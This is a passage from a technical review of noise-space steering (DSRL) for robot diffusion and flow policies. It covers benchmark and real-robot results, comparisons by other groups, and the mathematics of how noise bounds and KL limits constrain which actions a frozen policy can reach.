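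One LIBERO task is weak evidence, but this one left room for improvement because π0 had not been trained on it. Much of the benchmark now leaves little room, even for policies trained without reinforcement learning. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), one such policy, an ordinary flow-matching VLA, scored between 93 and 97 percent on three of the four standard LIBERO suites and 81 percent on the fourth.

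### Learning from a fixed dataset

OGBench is a benchmark for offline learning. For each of ten tasks, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a flow policy on the dataset, froze it, and ran DSRL-NA on the same data with four seeds. They compared the results with those of ten other methods. The table gives success rates in percent, with one standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | Base policy | DSRL | Best other method |
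|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large | 0 | 40 ± 29 | 91 ± 10 (ReBRAC) |
| antmaze-giant | 0 | 0 ± 0 | 27 ± 22 (ReBRAC) |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 0 | 34 ± 20 | 69 ± 19 (IFQL) |
| humanoidmaze-large | 0 | 10 ± 12 | 7 ± 6 (FQL) |
| antsoccer-arena | 0 | 28 ± 9 | 39 ± 6 (FQL) |
| cube-single | 3 | 93 ± 14 | 97 ± 2 (FQL) |
| cube-double | 0 | 53 ± 14 | 36 ± 6 (FQL) |
| scene | 0 | 88 ± 9 | 76 ± 9 (FQL) |
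| puzzle-3x3 | 0 | 0 ± 0 | 16 ± 5 (FQL) |
| puzzle-4x4 | 0 | 37 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 (IDQL) |

DSRL has the highest score on four tasks and comes within four points of the best on cube-single. Its lead on humanoidmaze-large is much smaller than the spread between seeds. It is far behind ReBRAC on antmaze-large, and it never succeeds on puzzle-3x3. FQL, which trains a separate one-step policy to get high critic values while staying close to a flow policy, succeeds 16 percent of the time on puzzle-3x3. Averaged over all ten tasks, DSRL and FQL are practically tied, at 38.3 and 38.5 percent. Each is ahead on five tasks, and FQL's largest lead is on antmaze-large, where it scores 80 percent against DSRL's 40.

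DSRL also had an advantage in the comparison because it averaged the estimates of ten critics, while the other methods had two each. The networks were the same size and trained for the same number of steps, but more critics usually give steadier estimates, so some of DSRL's wins might shrink if every method had ten. Wagenmaker and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the paper that introduced FQL, whose first author also worked on DSRL.

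### How a policy that never succeeds can reach 88 percent

Before steering, nine of the ten base policies scored 0 and the tenth scored 3. Choosing the noise raised one of them to 88 percent, which seems odd because every action still comes from the frozen policy.

Much of this is due to the data. In the manipulation datasets, which OGBench labels "play", the arm moves objects around without working toward the goal later used in the test. In the scene task, it opens and closes a drawer and a window, moves a cube and presses buttons that lock things. A policy that clones these recordings can do all of this, but in a random order, and passing the test requires one particular arrangement.

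Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, give a formula that shows how quickly the odds fall. If a task has $N$ stages and the policy completes stage $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

A policy can have a success rate near zero and still produce every movement a task requires. In a hypothetical task that needs five correct choices in a row, a base policy that makes each choice correctly a quarter of the time succeeds in about 0.1 percent of attempts, which rounds to 0. If a noise actor raises each probability to 97.5 percent, the success rate rises to 88 percent.

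The critic can learn which choices are right even if no recording shows the whole task. One recording may show the arm opening the drawer, and another the arm putting the cube into a drawer that is already open. Each critic update passes value back from the next situation to the current one, so the value of the finished task can reach the moment before the drawer opens. Getting a first reward is harder in online learning, because the robot has to come across it by itself, whereas an offline dataset can already contain rewards.

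A base score of 0 is therefore a poor predictor of what steering can do. Scene and puzzle-3x3 both started at 0, but scene reached 88 percent while puzzle-3x3 stayed at 0. Puzzle size doesn't explain the failure either, since DSRL reached 37 percent on the larger 4x4 board.

### Results on real robots

In the smallest and fastest real-robot experiment, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 10 human demonstrations of a Franka arm putting a cube in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 2 of 10 test attempts at first, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 episodes of DSRL. RLPD, which learned motor commands directly and used the same demonstrations as extra data, succeeded in 0 of 10, even when a person occasionally stepped in to correct the robot.

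They then steered a more general policy on a cheaper arm, the WidowX. The policy had been trained on the Bridge V2 dataset, which has more than 60,000 recordings of many different tasks. Within 100 to 150 episodes per task, DSRL significantly improved the policy at moving the toy mushroom, closing a drawer and stacking a block, while RLPD again learned nothing. The tests had 20 attempts for the mushroom task and 10 for each of the others.

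π0 was the largest policy they steered on a real robot. On a Franka arm, it learned to turn on a toaster more reliably in 80 episodes and to put a spoon on a plate in 65. As far as Wagenmaker and colleagues knew, nobody had previously improved π0 with reinforcement learning on a real robot.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used DSRL on the WidowX again, with two new tasks: putting a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. The scenes were not in the training data. With a person judging success, training took 6,000 steps per task, or at least 86 episodes. This is a useful but not independent repetition of the earlier result.

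The table gives the exact counts for the real-robot results. The last column is the 95 percent confidence interval for the steered policy's success rate, roughly the range of true rates that fit the count.

| Robot and task | Base policy | Steered | Interval for steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, cube in bowl | 2/10 | 9/10 | 55–100% |
| Franka with π0, toaster | 5/20 | 18/20 | 68–99% |
| Franka with π0, spoon | 15/20 | 19/20 | 75–100% |
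| WidowX, monkey on towel | 1/20 | 15/20 | 51–91% |
| WidowX, open drawer | 2/20 | 18/20 | 68–99% |

With so few attempts, the final success rates are uncertain. The cube policy's true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 98 percent. The evidence that it improved is much stronger, because a gap as large as 2 successes against 9 would occur only about once in 180 such comparisons if steering had made no difference. The spoon result is only weak evidence of improvement, since a gap of four successes in 20 would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time.

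The intervals reflect only chance variation between test attempts. They don't include variation between training runs, which the simulated experiments measured with several seeds, or differences between the tasks researchers choose and those a user might need.

### Steering under inference latency

Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, tested steering on tasks that look more like factory work. Their two-armed robot used π0.5, fine-tuned on a small set of demonstrations. It had to line up a power connector with two pins and push it into an inverter box, put a shoe into a narrow bag, and pick up a bag lying on its side and place it straight with both arms. ARLI, their method for steering while the robot keeps moving, raised the success rate on these tasks from about 40 percent to nearly 100.

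Those percentages are averages over the last 10 training episodes, with no separate test. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of 69 percent. The comparison with plain DSRL is more convincing because ARLI did better on all three tasks, although DSRL eventually matched it on the shoe task after nearly twice as long. Giving the noise actor the commands being executed was enough for two of the tasks, but placing the bag also required the newer camera image.

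Zhu and colleagues tested ARLI on four simulated tasks with three seeds each. It learned faster than DSRL and reached a higher final success rate. It also beat residual reinforcement learning, which learns a small correction to add to each command. This is somewhat surprising, since a residual policy can respond to the newest observation at every step, while ARLI can do so only once per chunk. Zhu and colleagues chose three of the tasks partly because delay hurt the base policy on them, so the benefit may be smaller on slower tasks.

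They also give a bound on how much the delay can cost. Let $k$ be the length of an action chunk and $d$ the delay in steps. Let $\omega_d$ be the most that the robot can lose, in expected return, by choosing its next chunk $d$ steps early. Then a policy $\hat\pi$ that standard Q-learning finds with delayed observations satisfies

$$V^\star - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\omega_d}{1 - \gamma^{\,k-d}},$$

where $V^\star$ is the best return possible with chunks of that length and no delay. The denominator adds up the losses from all later decisions. With chunks of 20 steps, a delay of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total loss is at most about 10.5 times $\omega_d$. The guarantee is therefore useful when the scene hardly changes during the wait, and weak when a moving object can spoil the plan.

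### Use in company laboratories

The most demanding task so far is probably lacing a shoe. *GR-RL* (Li, Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trained a two-armed mobile robot to thread a lace through a shoe's eyelets. The robot had to handle soft material with millimeter precision, and it received a reward of 1 only when the lace was through the correct eyelet and back on the table.

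ByteDance's original VLA, cloned from all the demonstrations, succeeded 45.7 percent of the time. Removing the parts of the demonstrations where the operator made mistakes raised this to 61.6 percent, and adding mirror images of the data raised it to 72.7 percent. Steering the policy with reinforcement learning on its noise then raised it to 83.3 percent. This last step contributed 10.6 of the 37.6 percentage points gained and removed almost two fifths of the remaining failures.

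Before steering, the robot made 673 attempts with the existing policy to collect data for preparing the critics. It then trained for 50 steps after every 12 new attempts, and the final version came from step 500, after about 120 new attempts. Success fell at first, then recovered, and its running average over 24 attempts passed 90 percent. The final test gave 83.3 percent, which is a good reason for caution about success rates measured during training. Li and colleagues don't give the number of test attempts, but they would have needed roughly 240 with each policy to reliably detect a true difference between 72.7 and 83.3 percent. They also report that the robot's behavior could drift during online training, perhaps because the noise actor was too small or because credit was hard to assign in such a large noise space.

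Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, compared DSRL with its own method, RLT, in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026). RLT also keeps the VLA frozen during reinforcement learning, but it trains a small network that edits the finished actions. The task was plugging in an Ethernet cable, with 50 attempts per method. DSRL and RLT had similar success rates, but the base policy was already reliable on this task, so success rate was a weak test of the difference between them.

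RLT did improve speed much more than DSRL, halving the average number of steps the base policy needed. The base policy tended to approach the port, back off and try again. RLT learned to push the connector in with one movement and, if it caught, to wiggle it while pressing, which the demonstrations never showed. Xu and colleagues attribute DSRL's smaller gain to the way it keeps the robot close to the base policy. One of them, Sergey Levine, is also an author of the DSRL paper, so they seem unlikely to be biased against DSRL.

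These are all laboratory results, and none of the papers describes a steered robot in regular commercial service. The method also extends beyond robot arms. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) applies the two-critic version of DSRL to navigation among people.

### When other groups ran DSRL

DSRL's least favorable results come from researchers who compared it with their own methods. Su and colleagues tested several methods on three long tasks: putting two earbuds in their case, sorting ten LEGO bricks, and moving a cable from one router to another. Each method started from the same fine-tuned π0.5, got the same amount of robot time, and was tested on 20 episodes per task. On average, DSRL did not significantly improve on the base policy. Su and colleagues' own method, PARTS, raised success on the cable task from 50 to 95 percent by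 training small corrections only for the stages that usually failed.

DSRL had very little time to learn in this comparison. On the LEGO task, each method got 17 minutes of robot time, or eight to nine full attempts at 120 seconds each. Wagenmaker and colleagues collected more episodes than that before they began training. PARTS also got a reward for each attempt at a difficult stage, after people had identified those stages, while DSRL was rewarded only at the end of the whole task. The experiment is good evidence that DSRL is a poor choice for a long task when robot time is limited, but it can't show how well DSRL would have performed with 100 episodes.

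In *TMRL* (2026), DSRL failed to learn any of three real-robot tasks with π0, which included putting a toy shrimp in a drawer and pressing a button. These failures are harder to attribute to a small budget, because a competing method solved the same tasks almost perfectly. TMRL adds noise to the policy's context during pretraining so that the policy can later produce a wider range of actions. The pretrained policy often reached for the wrong object, and *TMRL* attributes DSRL's failure to tasks that lie beyond what the base policy covers. But some rare noise vector may still make the robot reach for the right object, and a failed training run doesn't show whether no such vector exists or the noise actor never found it.

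## What the frozen policy rules out, and what it only makes unlikely

DSRL failed on some tasks in *TMRL*. Whether any noise vector could have solved them matters for safety as well as performance, because a noise actor that can reach every useful action can probably reach harmful ones too. For an idealized flow policy, the mathematics fairly clearly implies that each action has a noise vector that produces it, and the frozen policy determines only how unusual that vector is.

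### The claim that conservatism comes free

When Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that offline DSRL needs no separate penalty, they rely on a bold claim about the frozen policy: any noise vector whatsoever leads to an action that resembles the training data. In symbols,

$$\{\,f(o, w) : w \in \mathbb{R}^d\,\} \subseteq \mathcal{S}(o),$$

where $\mathcal{S}(o)$ is the set of actions that the demonstrators might have taken after observation $o$. If this holds, the frozen policy is a support constraint, and the noise actor can safely search the whole noise space.

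The practical advice from Wagenmaker and colleagues rests on a different assumption, that some noise vectors may not produce ordinary actions. During training, the network sees almost no noise vectors that are improbable under a standard Gaussian. They warn that its output for such vectors may be unreliable, which is why they use the noise bound $b_{\mathcal{W}}$.

### Latent actions before diffusion policies

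Before DSRL, Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) used a frozen network as a support constraint in *PLAS* ("policy in the latent action space") to keep offline learning away from actions that the data don't cover. In their view, the usual penalty for straying from the data competes with the return and discourages rare actions even when they are the best ones.

PLAS first trained a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an action into a latent vector, and its decoder turns the latent vector and the current situation back into an action. Training also pushes the latent vectors toward a standard Gaussian. PLAS then froze the decoder and trained a small policy to choose the latent vector. DSRL uses the same arrangement, but the PLAS decoder needs only one pass to produce an action, so PLAS could train the small policy by backpropagating through it.

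Besides relying on the decoder, Zhou and colleagues limited every latent entry to the range from −2 to 2, reasoning that latent vectors that are likely under the Gaussian should decode to actions that are likely in the data. Within that range, the policy could pick any vector without penalty, however rare the resulting action was. They expected a larger limit to allow out-of-distribution actions and a smaller one to restrict the choice of actions. They tried limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. A limit of 2 worked well on most of their locomotion datasets, but 0.5 worked best on two.

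Being able to choose rare actions helped a real robot slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth. The data were about 7,000 steps from an earlier reinforcement learning run and only five expert episodes. Behavior cloning failed because most of the data was poor, but PLAS performed almost as well as the expert.

Zhou and colleagues also let the policy leave the decoder's range by adding a learned correction of limited size to each command, where commands run from −1 to 1. On one dataset for a simulated walker, a correction of up to 0.1 raised the score from 44.6 to 66.9. On a similar dataset for a hopper, the same correction lowered the score from 32.9 to 17.5, and a correction of up to 0.2 lowered it to 2.5. So the decoder and the limit together did restrict the robot, which hurt on the walker dataset but helped on the hopper dataset.

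Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Let Offline RL Flow*, replaced the decoder with a normalizing flow like PARROT's and ran into the weakness. In preliminary experiments, the actor chose larger and larger latent vectors as it was trained to maximize the critic's value. The paper illustrates this with a flow that had learned its training data well, a set of points forming two interleaved half-circles. Ordinary Gaussian noise gave points on the half-circles, but multiplying the noise by larger factors made more points land elsewhere.

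### An exact flow excludes nothing

The same thing can happen with a flow-matching policy. A velocity field is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that the velocities at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. An ordinary feedforward network has this property. If the field also changes continuously with time, then by a standard theorem on differential equations, exactly one path passes through each point at each moment.

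One can therefore pick any action $a$, however absurd, place it at time 1 and follow the velocity field backwards to time 0. The path ends at exactly one noise vector, $f^{-1}(o, a)$. The noise-to-action map is thus an invertible map of the whole space onto itself. For a smooth field, the probability density of an action under the base policy is

$$p(a \mid o) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(f^{-1}(o, a);\, 0, I\right)\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(o, a)}{\partial a}\right|.$$

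The Gaussian density is positive everywhere, and the determinant is never zero because the map is invertible, so every action has positive density. The base policy's support is therefore the entire action space, and requiring the steered policy to stay within it rules out no actions.

A real robot's strict limits, such as the range of its joints, come from its hardware and controller, so they would also apply to a policy that ignored the demonstrations.

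The theorem doesn't apply to the toy flow from the first section, where no noise vector gives the action 0.5, because that flow's ideal velocity field is not Lipschitz. As time approaches 1, points slightly to the left and right of zero have to separate faster and faster, without limit. A trained network can only approximate such a field, and human demonstrations don't consist of two exactly repeated commands anyway.

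The Lipschitz constant also limits how much the map can stretch or squeeze distances:

$$e^{-L}\,\|w - w'\| \;\le\; \|f(o,w) - f(o,w')\| \;\le\; e^{L}\,\|w - w'\|.$$

The frozen policy thus determines how much a change in noise changes the action. A large change in noise has only a slight effect where the demonstrators all did nearly the same thing, but may switch the robot from one route to another where they did different things. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPAR* that an actor trained directly on a critic's gradient tends to leave the region of the data, because errors in the critic create false peaks in its value estimates outside that region. Working through noise space usefully slows the actor in directions in which the demonstrations hardly varied, although it can still leave the region by choosing larger noise.

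Bounding the noise makes some actions impossible to reach. If every noise entry stays between $-b_{\mathcal{W}}$ and $b_{\mathcal{W}}$, the actor can reach only the actions that the frozen policy produces from noise in that box. These actions occupy a limited region of the action space, with its shape determined by the frozen policy and its size by the bound.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *ReFORM*, turned this into a guarantee by training the base policy itself on noise from a ball instead of a Gaussian. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes that noise within the original bounded region cannot take the policy outside the base policy's support. But that support may extend beyond the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the cloned policy has learned to produce some out-of-distribution actions, the steered policy can produce them too.

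### Few steps, folded maps and random samplers

Robots approximate the flow with $K$ equal steps, each of which replaces $x$ by $x + v_\theta(o, x, t)/K$. A step is guaranteed to be invertible if $L$, the Lipschitz constant of $v_\theta$ in $x$, is smaller than $K$. π0 uses ten steps, so it has this guarantee only if $L$ is below 10. With a larger $L$, two noise vectors may give the same action, and some other actions may become unreachable.

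The last step has a property that supports the claim of built-in conservatism. A perfectly trained network outputs the average velocity $\mathbb{E}[a - w \mid x_t = x]$. Since $x = (1-t)w + ta$, this is equal to $(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x_t = x] - x)/(1-t)$. The last step starts at $t = 1 - 1/K$, so the result is

$$x + \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[a \mid x_t = x] - x}{1/K} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid x_t = x].$$

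The final action is a weighted average of demonstrated actions, whatever noise the process started from. So if the demonstrators never moved the arm faster than some speed, a perfect network sampled in finitely many steps wouldn't either. The last step of DDIM sampling is similar, because it outputs the network's estimate of the clean action.

This is probably the best argument for the claim, but it has two weaknesses. First, an average of good actions isn't always a good action, since the average of a left turn and a right turn may be a collision. Second, the network learns the correct average only where it has training examples. Noise vectors in the tail of the Gaussian lead through regions that training almost never covered, so the network's output there need not be an average at all.

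The noise actor's design can also exclude actions. Repeating the same noise across π0's 50 steps makes almost all action chunks unreachable, even if the noise is unbounded. This excludes most of the demonstrated chunks as well as the undemonstrated ones.

If a random sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise to the action at its last step, every starting vector can lead to every action, so no action is strictly impossible.

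### Measuring the change in nats

A density constraint would limit how far steering moves the odds. In their paper from October 2026, Lu and colleagues relate the change in the noise distribution to the change in behavior. Let $\rho$ be the standard Gaussian and $\pi^w$ the noise actor's distribution for one observation, and let $\mu^a$ and $\pi^a$ be the action distributions that result from them. Then

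$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^a \,\|\, \mu^a) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^w \,\|\, \rho).$$

So a limit on the noise divergence, which is easy to calculate, also limits the divergence between the action distributions. The reason is that turning noise into actions can merge differences but can't create new ones. The chain rule for KL divergence gives the exact gap:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^w \,\|\, \rho) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^a \,\|\, \mu^a) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^a}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(w \mid a) \,\|\, \rho(w \mid a)\big).$$

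The last term compares how the actor and the Gaussian choose among noise vectors that lead to the same action. Suppose that in the evenly split toy flow, the actor draws Gaussian noise with mean $m = 1.5$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. Its divergence from the standard Gaussian is $\tfrac12(m^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$ per entry, or 2.93 nats here. Only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of this comes from the change in behavior, from going right half the time to always going right. The other 2.24 nats come from drawing noise from a narrow range of positive numbers, even though any positive number leads to the same action.

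Lu and colleagues' first proposition says how to avoid this waste. For a target distribution $q$ over actions, the cheapest noise distribution that produces it has the density

$$\pi^{*}(w) = \rho(w)\,\frac{q(f(o,w))}{\mu^a(f(o,w))},$$

and its divergence from the Gaussian is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \mu^a)$. (The fraction is the ratio of the two action densities, or of the two probabilities if the actions are discrete.) In the toy flow, the cheapest distribution is simply the positive half of the Gaussian, at 0.69 nats.

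The proposition holds for a fixed observation and needs several assumptions:

- the noise-to-action map is deterministic;
- the target gives no probability to anything that is impossible under the base policy, and its divergence from the base policy is finite;
- the actor can represent any noise distribution at all.

The last assumption fails in practice, since noise actors usually output a Gaussian with independent entries and can't truncate it at zero. With a random sampler, the inequality still holds, but there may be no noise distribution that reaches equality or even produces the target. With an exact flow, every noise distribution reaches equality, because each action comes from only one noise vector, which makes the last term of the chain rule zero.

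In a second proposition, Lu and colleagues compare noise steering with two other ways to reach a required average performance: retraining the network that generates the actions, and correcting that network's output. The minimum information cost of steering is never higher than that of either alternative. They assume an unrestricted noise actor, a deterministic base policy, and a bounded measure of performance. They also assume the same fixed distribution of observations for all methods, though a real robot's observations change as its policy improves.

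More importantly, Lu and colleagues measure the change to a policy on the noise and the actions jointly. By this measure, as they note, retraining a deterministic network counts as an infinite change as soon as the same noise gives a slightly different action. The retrained policy may still have the same distribution of actions as a steered one. The proposition therefore shows that steering wastes no information in principle, but it isn't evidence that steered robots stay closer to their demonstrations than retrained ones.

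### Where the two kinds of constraint come apart

A finite KL divergence implies a support constraint, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the reverse is false. Their counterexample uses two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, one of them shifted by $\mu$. Both have the whole number line as their support, but the divergence between them is $\mu^2/2$, which grows without limit as the shift increases. Similarly, a noise actor can move its mean any distance from zero without leaving the support of the original Gaussian.

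A deterministic noise actor is an even clearer case. Suppose it always outputs 0.3 for a certain observation. This is an ordinary noise value, and the base policy might have produced the same action by itself. But a continuous Gaussian gives any single number a probability of zero, so the KL divergence from the actor's noise distribution to the Gaussian is infinite. With an exact flow, the divergence between the action distributions is infinite too. By the usual measure for a density constraint, this actor is therefore as far from the base policy as possible.

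Infinite divergence occurs in practice. Lu and colleagues tested their actors in simulation at the mean of each actor's noise distribution, so the policies they evaluated there all had an infinite divergence. Actors that still sample their noise can also move far from the standard normal. If the noise vector has 28 entries and the actor has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3 in each, every entry is well within the usual range of a standard normal, but the divergence is about 35 nats for a single chunk. These divergences add up over an episode.

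A small divergence doesn't rule out extreme noise either. For example, a distribution over a single noise value could follow the standard Gaussian 99 percent of the time and otherwise draw from a Gaussian centered on 6. Its divergence would be at most 0.18 nats, yet one decision in a hundred would use noise around 6, a value the base policy would exceed only about once in a billion draws. Because the divergence is an average, it can stay low even when a few decisions use noise far outside anything the network encountered in training.

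Some offline methods replace KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Zhang and colleagues show that limiting this distance doesn't enforce a support constraint, because a policy can move a little probability just outside the demonstrated actions while keeping the distance arbitrarily small.

### A common mode and a rare one

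A one-dimensional example shows how the bound and the base policy work together. Suppose that for some observation the base policy's actions form two clusters, or modes. One is centered on −1 and contains 90 percent of the actions, and the other is centered on +1 and contains 10 percent. Within each mode, the actions have a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise-to-action map is increasing, so larger noise always gives a larger action. This is enough to determine the map, because the share of noise below any value must equal the share of actions below the corresponding action:

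$$\Phi(w) = 0.9\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a+1}{0.1}\right) + 0.1\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-1}{0.1}\right),$$

where $\Phi(w)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian value lies below $w$.

The policy produces the rare mode when the noise is above 1.28, which happens 10 percent of the time under a standard Gaussian. Sampling only from this range, without changing the relative probabilities within it, gives a KL divergence from the standard Gaussian of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. An actor that draws Gaussian noise with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.2 produces the rare mode 99.5 percent of the time, with a KL divergence of 2.75 nats.

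The action 1.5 is five standard deviations beyond the center of the rare mode, so no demonstrator is likely to have taken it. The map still produces this action from a noise value near 5.4, which ordinary sampling would exceed about three times in 100 million draws. But a noise actor without a bound can output 5.4 every time.

A bound of 1.5 prevents this. The largest reachable action is then about 0.96, so the actor can use only roughly the lower third of the rare mode. If the rare mode contains only 5 percent of the actions, however, it begins at noise 1.64, which is above the bound. The largest reachable action is then about −0.79, so the robot can't go right at all.

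| Noise bound | Largest action, rare mode 10% | Largest action, rare mode 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.93 | −0.94 |
| 1.0 | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | −0.79 |
| 2.0 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 3.0 | 1.22 | 1.19 |

A bound therefore removes any action that lies in the tails of the noise, whether or not it was demonstrated. That action may be a dangerous movement or the only one that solves the task. In this example, a mode at the upper end is reachable with a bound of 0.5 only if it contains more than 31 percent of the actions. With a bound of 1.5, it needs more than 6.7 percent.

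The bound also allows bad actions between the modes. The action 0, for example, is halfway between them, ten standard deviations from each, and might mean driving straight into an obstacle that every demonstrator avoided. It corresponds to noise of about 1.28, an ordinary value. But the map is so steep there that all the actions between −0.5 and 0.5 come from a window of noise less than two millionths wide, so neither random sampling nor a noise actor is likely to land in that window.

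A real network may be less steep. By the Lipschitz inequality, a map that crosses this gap over a noise window two millionths wide needs an $L$ of at least 13. If $L$ were 5, the window would be at least 0.0067 wide, and about one ordinary draw in 850 would fall into it. The window can't close completely. A box of noise values is connected, and a continuous map keeps it connected, so whenever two separate modes are within reach, some path of actions between them is too. This is also true of Zhang and colleagues' bounded base policy.

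### The bound as the degree of conservatism

Zhang and colleagues came close to testing the frozen policy with no bound on the noise. On a simulated task with a single cube and poor-quality data, they used Gaussian noise for the base policy and let a second flow choose the noise freely. The resulting policy took severely out-of-distribution actions and learned nothing. DSRL might have done somewhat better, because its Gaussian actor is less flexible than their noise generator. Still, reward never changed the base policy, and cloning alone did not keep the actions in distribution.

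They then confined the noise to balls containing from 10 to 90 percent of the Gaussian's probability, and the results depended strongly on the ball's size. When they trained the base policy on bounded noise from the start, they could vary the radius by a factor of 16 without significantly changing the results. This suggests that the problem is the mismatch between a base policy trained on Gaussian noise and a limit imposed on its noise later.

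DSRL's settings reflect this mismatch. Wagenmaker and colleagues tuned the bound for each OGBench task as its "degree of conservatism". They used 0.5 for moving a single cube, both puzzles and the medium humanoid maze; 0.75 for the scene task, the large humanoid maze and ant soccer; 1.25 for the two ant mazes; and 1.5 for moving two cubes. Only 38 percent of standard Gaussian values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and for an action with five independent noise entries, all five would fall inside that range in less than 1 percent of ordinary draws. With a bound of 0.5, the actor therefore can't use most of the noise that the base policy normally receives.

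Even if the frozen weights made every action safe to evaluate, the bound on the noise would still have one purpose. DSRL-NA trains its noise critic on Gaussian samples, so the critic has very few examples of noise around 5 and may greatly overestimate its value. Training an unrestricted actor to maximize the critic's estimates would push it toward these errors, a familiar problem in offline learning that here occurs in noise space. The bound helps with both unsafe actions and critic errors, and the tuning alone doesn't show which of them made it necessary.

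The best bound also depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues kept DSRL's tuned bounds and ran it on five ant-maze tasks, first with data from an expert policy and then with data from a noisy, much worse one. DSRL's average normalized score fell from 82 to 0, while ReFORM, with the same settings throughout, scored 71 on the expert data and 72 on the noisy data. FQL also scored 0 on the noisy data with its usual penalty for leaving the data, but 58 with a penalty a tenth as strong. This suggests that DSRL's bound was too tight for the noisy data, but doesn't prove it, because Zhang and colleagues didn't retune DSRL, and its score on the two-cube tasks rose from 41 to 80 when the data got worse.

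PLAS already had the same weakness. Akimov and colleagues observed that its best latent limit varied between locomotion datasets, and that the only way to choose it was to train several policies and test each one in the environment. Offline learning is supposed to avoid such tests, and on a physical robot each test carries the risk that the limit was meant to remove.

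## Keeping the noise within the range the policy was trained on

In online learning, the robot tries the noise the actor proposes, so the rewards eventually reveal bad choices. The actor still needs a limit, because neither the reward nor SAC's entropy term keeps the noise close to the Gaussian samples used to train the base policy. Researchers have proposed several limits that restrict different things.

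### How the noise gets out of range

Simsir and Oguz showed the problem on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by raising the limit on the noise to 100. DSRL's usual limit for this task is 1.5 per entry, and an ordinary noise vector has a length of about 5. With the loose limit, DSRL's noise grew during training and its performance fell, on average over three seeds. Because DSRL normally uses a tighter limit, the experiment is evidence that the limit is necessary, not that DSRL usually fails.

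Lu and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the limit from their SAC experiments in simulation. The best success rate within 30 rounds of training fell from 93.4 to 32.0 percent with SmolVLA, and from 66.6 to 56.6 percent with a π0.5 policy trained on one demonstration per task. In the SmolVLA run, the highest training targets for the critics stayed above 1, although no episode could return more than 1. This suggests that the critics overestimated the value of distant noise and the actor moved toward it.

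The entropy term doesn't pull the noise back. For a Gaussian actor with means $m_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the entropy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \ln\left(2\pi e\,\sigma_j^2\right).$$

The means don't appear in it, so the actor can shift its noise any distance without losing entropy.

Lu and colleagues write that noise far from the standard Gaussian was tolerable in simulation but coincided with unsafe motions and emergency stops on real robots. They don't report the number of stops. In the only incident they describe, the arm accidentally touched the table during a run of 32 attempts, while the robot was learning to place colored beads with SAC.

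In the main simulated experiments, SAC could also choose only noise entries between −1 and 1, but on the real robot the limit was 5. By the end of the recorded training, the largest entry in a batch had reached 4.96. A Gaussian entry is that large about once in 1.4 million draws. The average size of the entries was only 1.04, compared with 0.80 for Gaussian noise, so a few extreme entries accounted for much of the departure from Gaussian noise.

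The critics' value estimates were also a warning sign. Over the last 200 updates, the two critics' estimates differed about six times as much for the actor's noise as for stored noise, and were 4.43 higher on average for the actor's noise. The incident is good evidence against a limit of 5 with so little data, but it can't show whether a limit of 1 would have prevented the contact. As Lu and colleagues point out, limiting the noise doesn't by itself guarantee anything about forces, collisions or joint positions.

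### How much deviation a policy tolerates

The squared length of a Gaussian noise vector with $d$ entries is a sum of $d$ squares, each averaging 1. Its mean is $d$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2d}$, so the length stays close to $\sqrt{d}$, the typical norm, with a relative standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2d}$. This is 13 percent for the 28 entries of a small Robomimic policy, 1.8 percent for the 1,600 entries of π0, and 0.1 percent for the 506,880 video noise entries of Cosmos3-Edge, a world-action model. A model with many noise entries is therefore trained on noise vectors of nearly the same length.

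In *LoRN*, researchers at NVIDIA tested other noise lengths by multiplying ordinary Gaussian noise by a factor and running the frozen policy from matched starting states, with at least 100 trials per factor. Cosmos3-Edge failed when the factor was outside the range from 0.95 to 1.05. DreamZero-14B, another world-action model, kept its success rate at factors from 0.1 to 1.2 but was failing by the time the factor reached 1.5.

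The size of the noise vector doesn't explain this difference. DreamZero-14B has 112,640 video noise entries, so the noise's length naturally varies by only about 0.2 percent, yet the model tolerated noise a tenth as long as usual. Even Cosmos3-Edge's narrow band extends about 50 standard deviations to either side of the usual length. Some of the gap may be due to the models working on different tasks. The band for a new policy can only be found by measuring it, which requires trials but no training.

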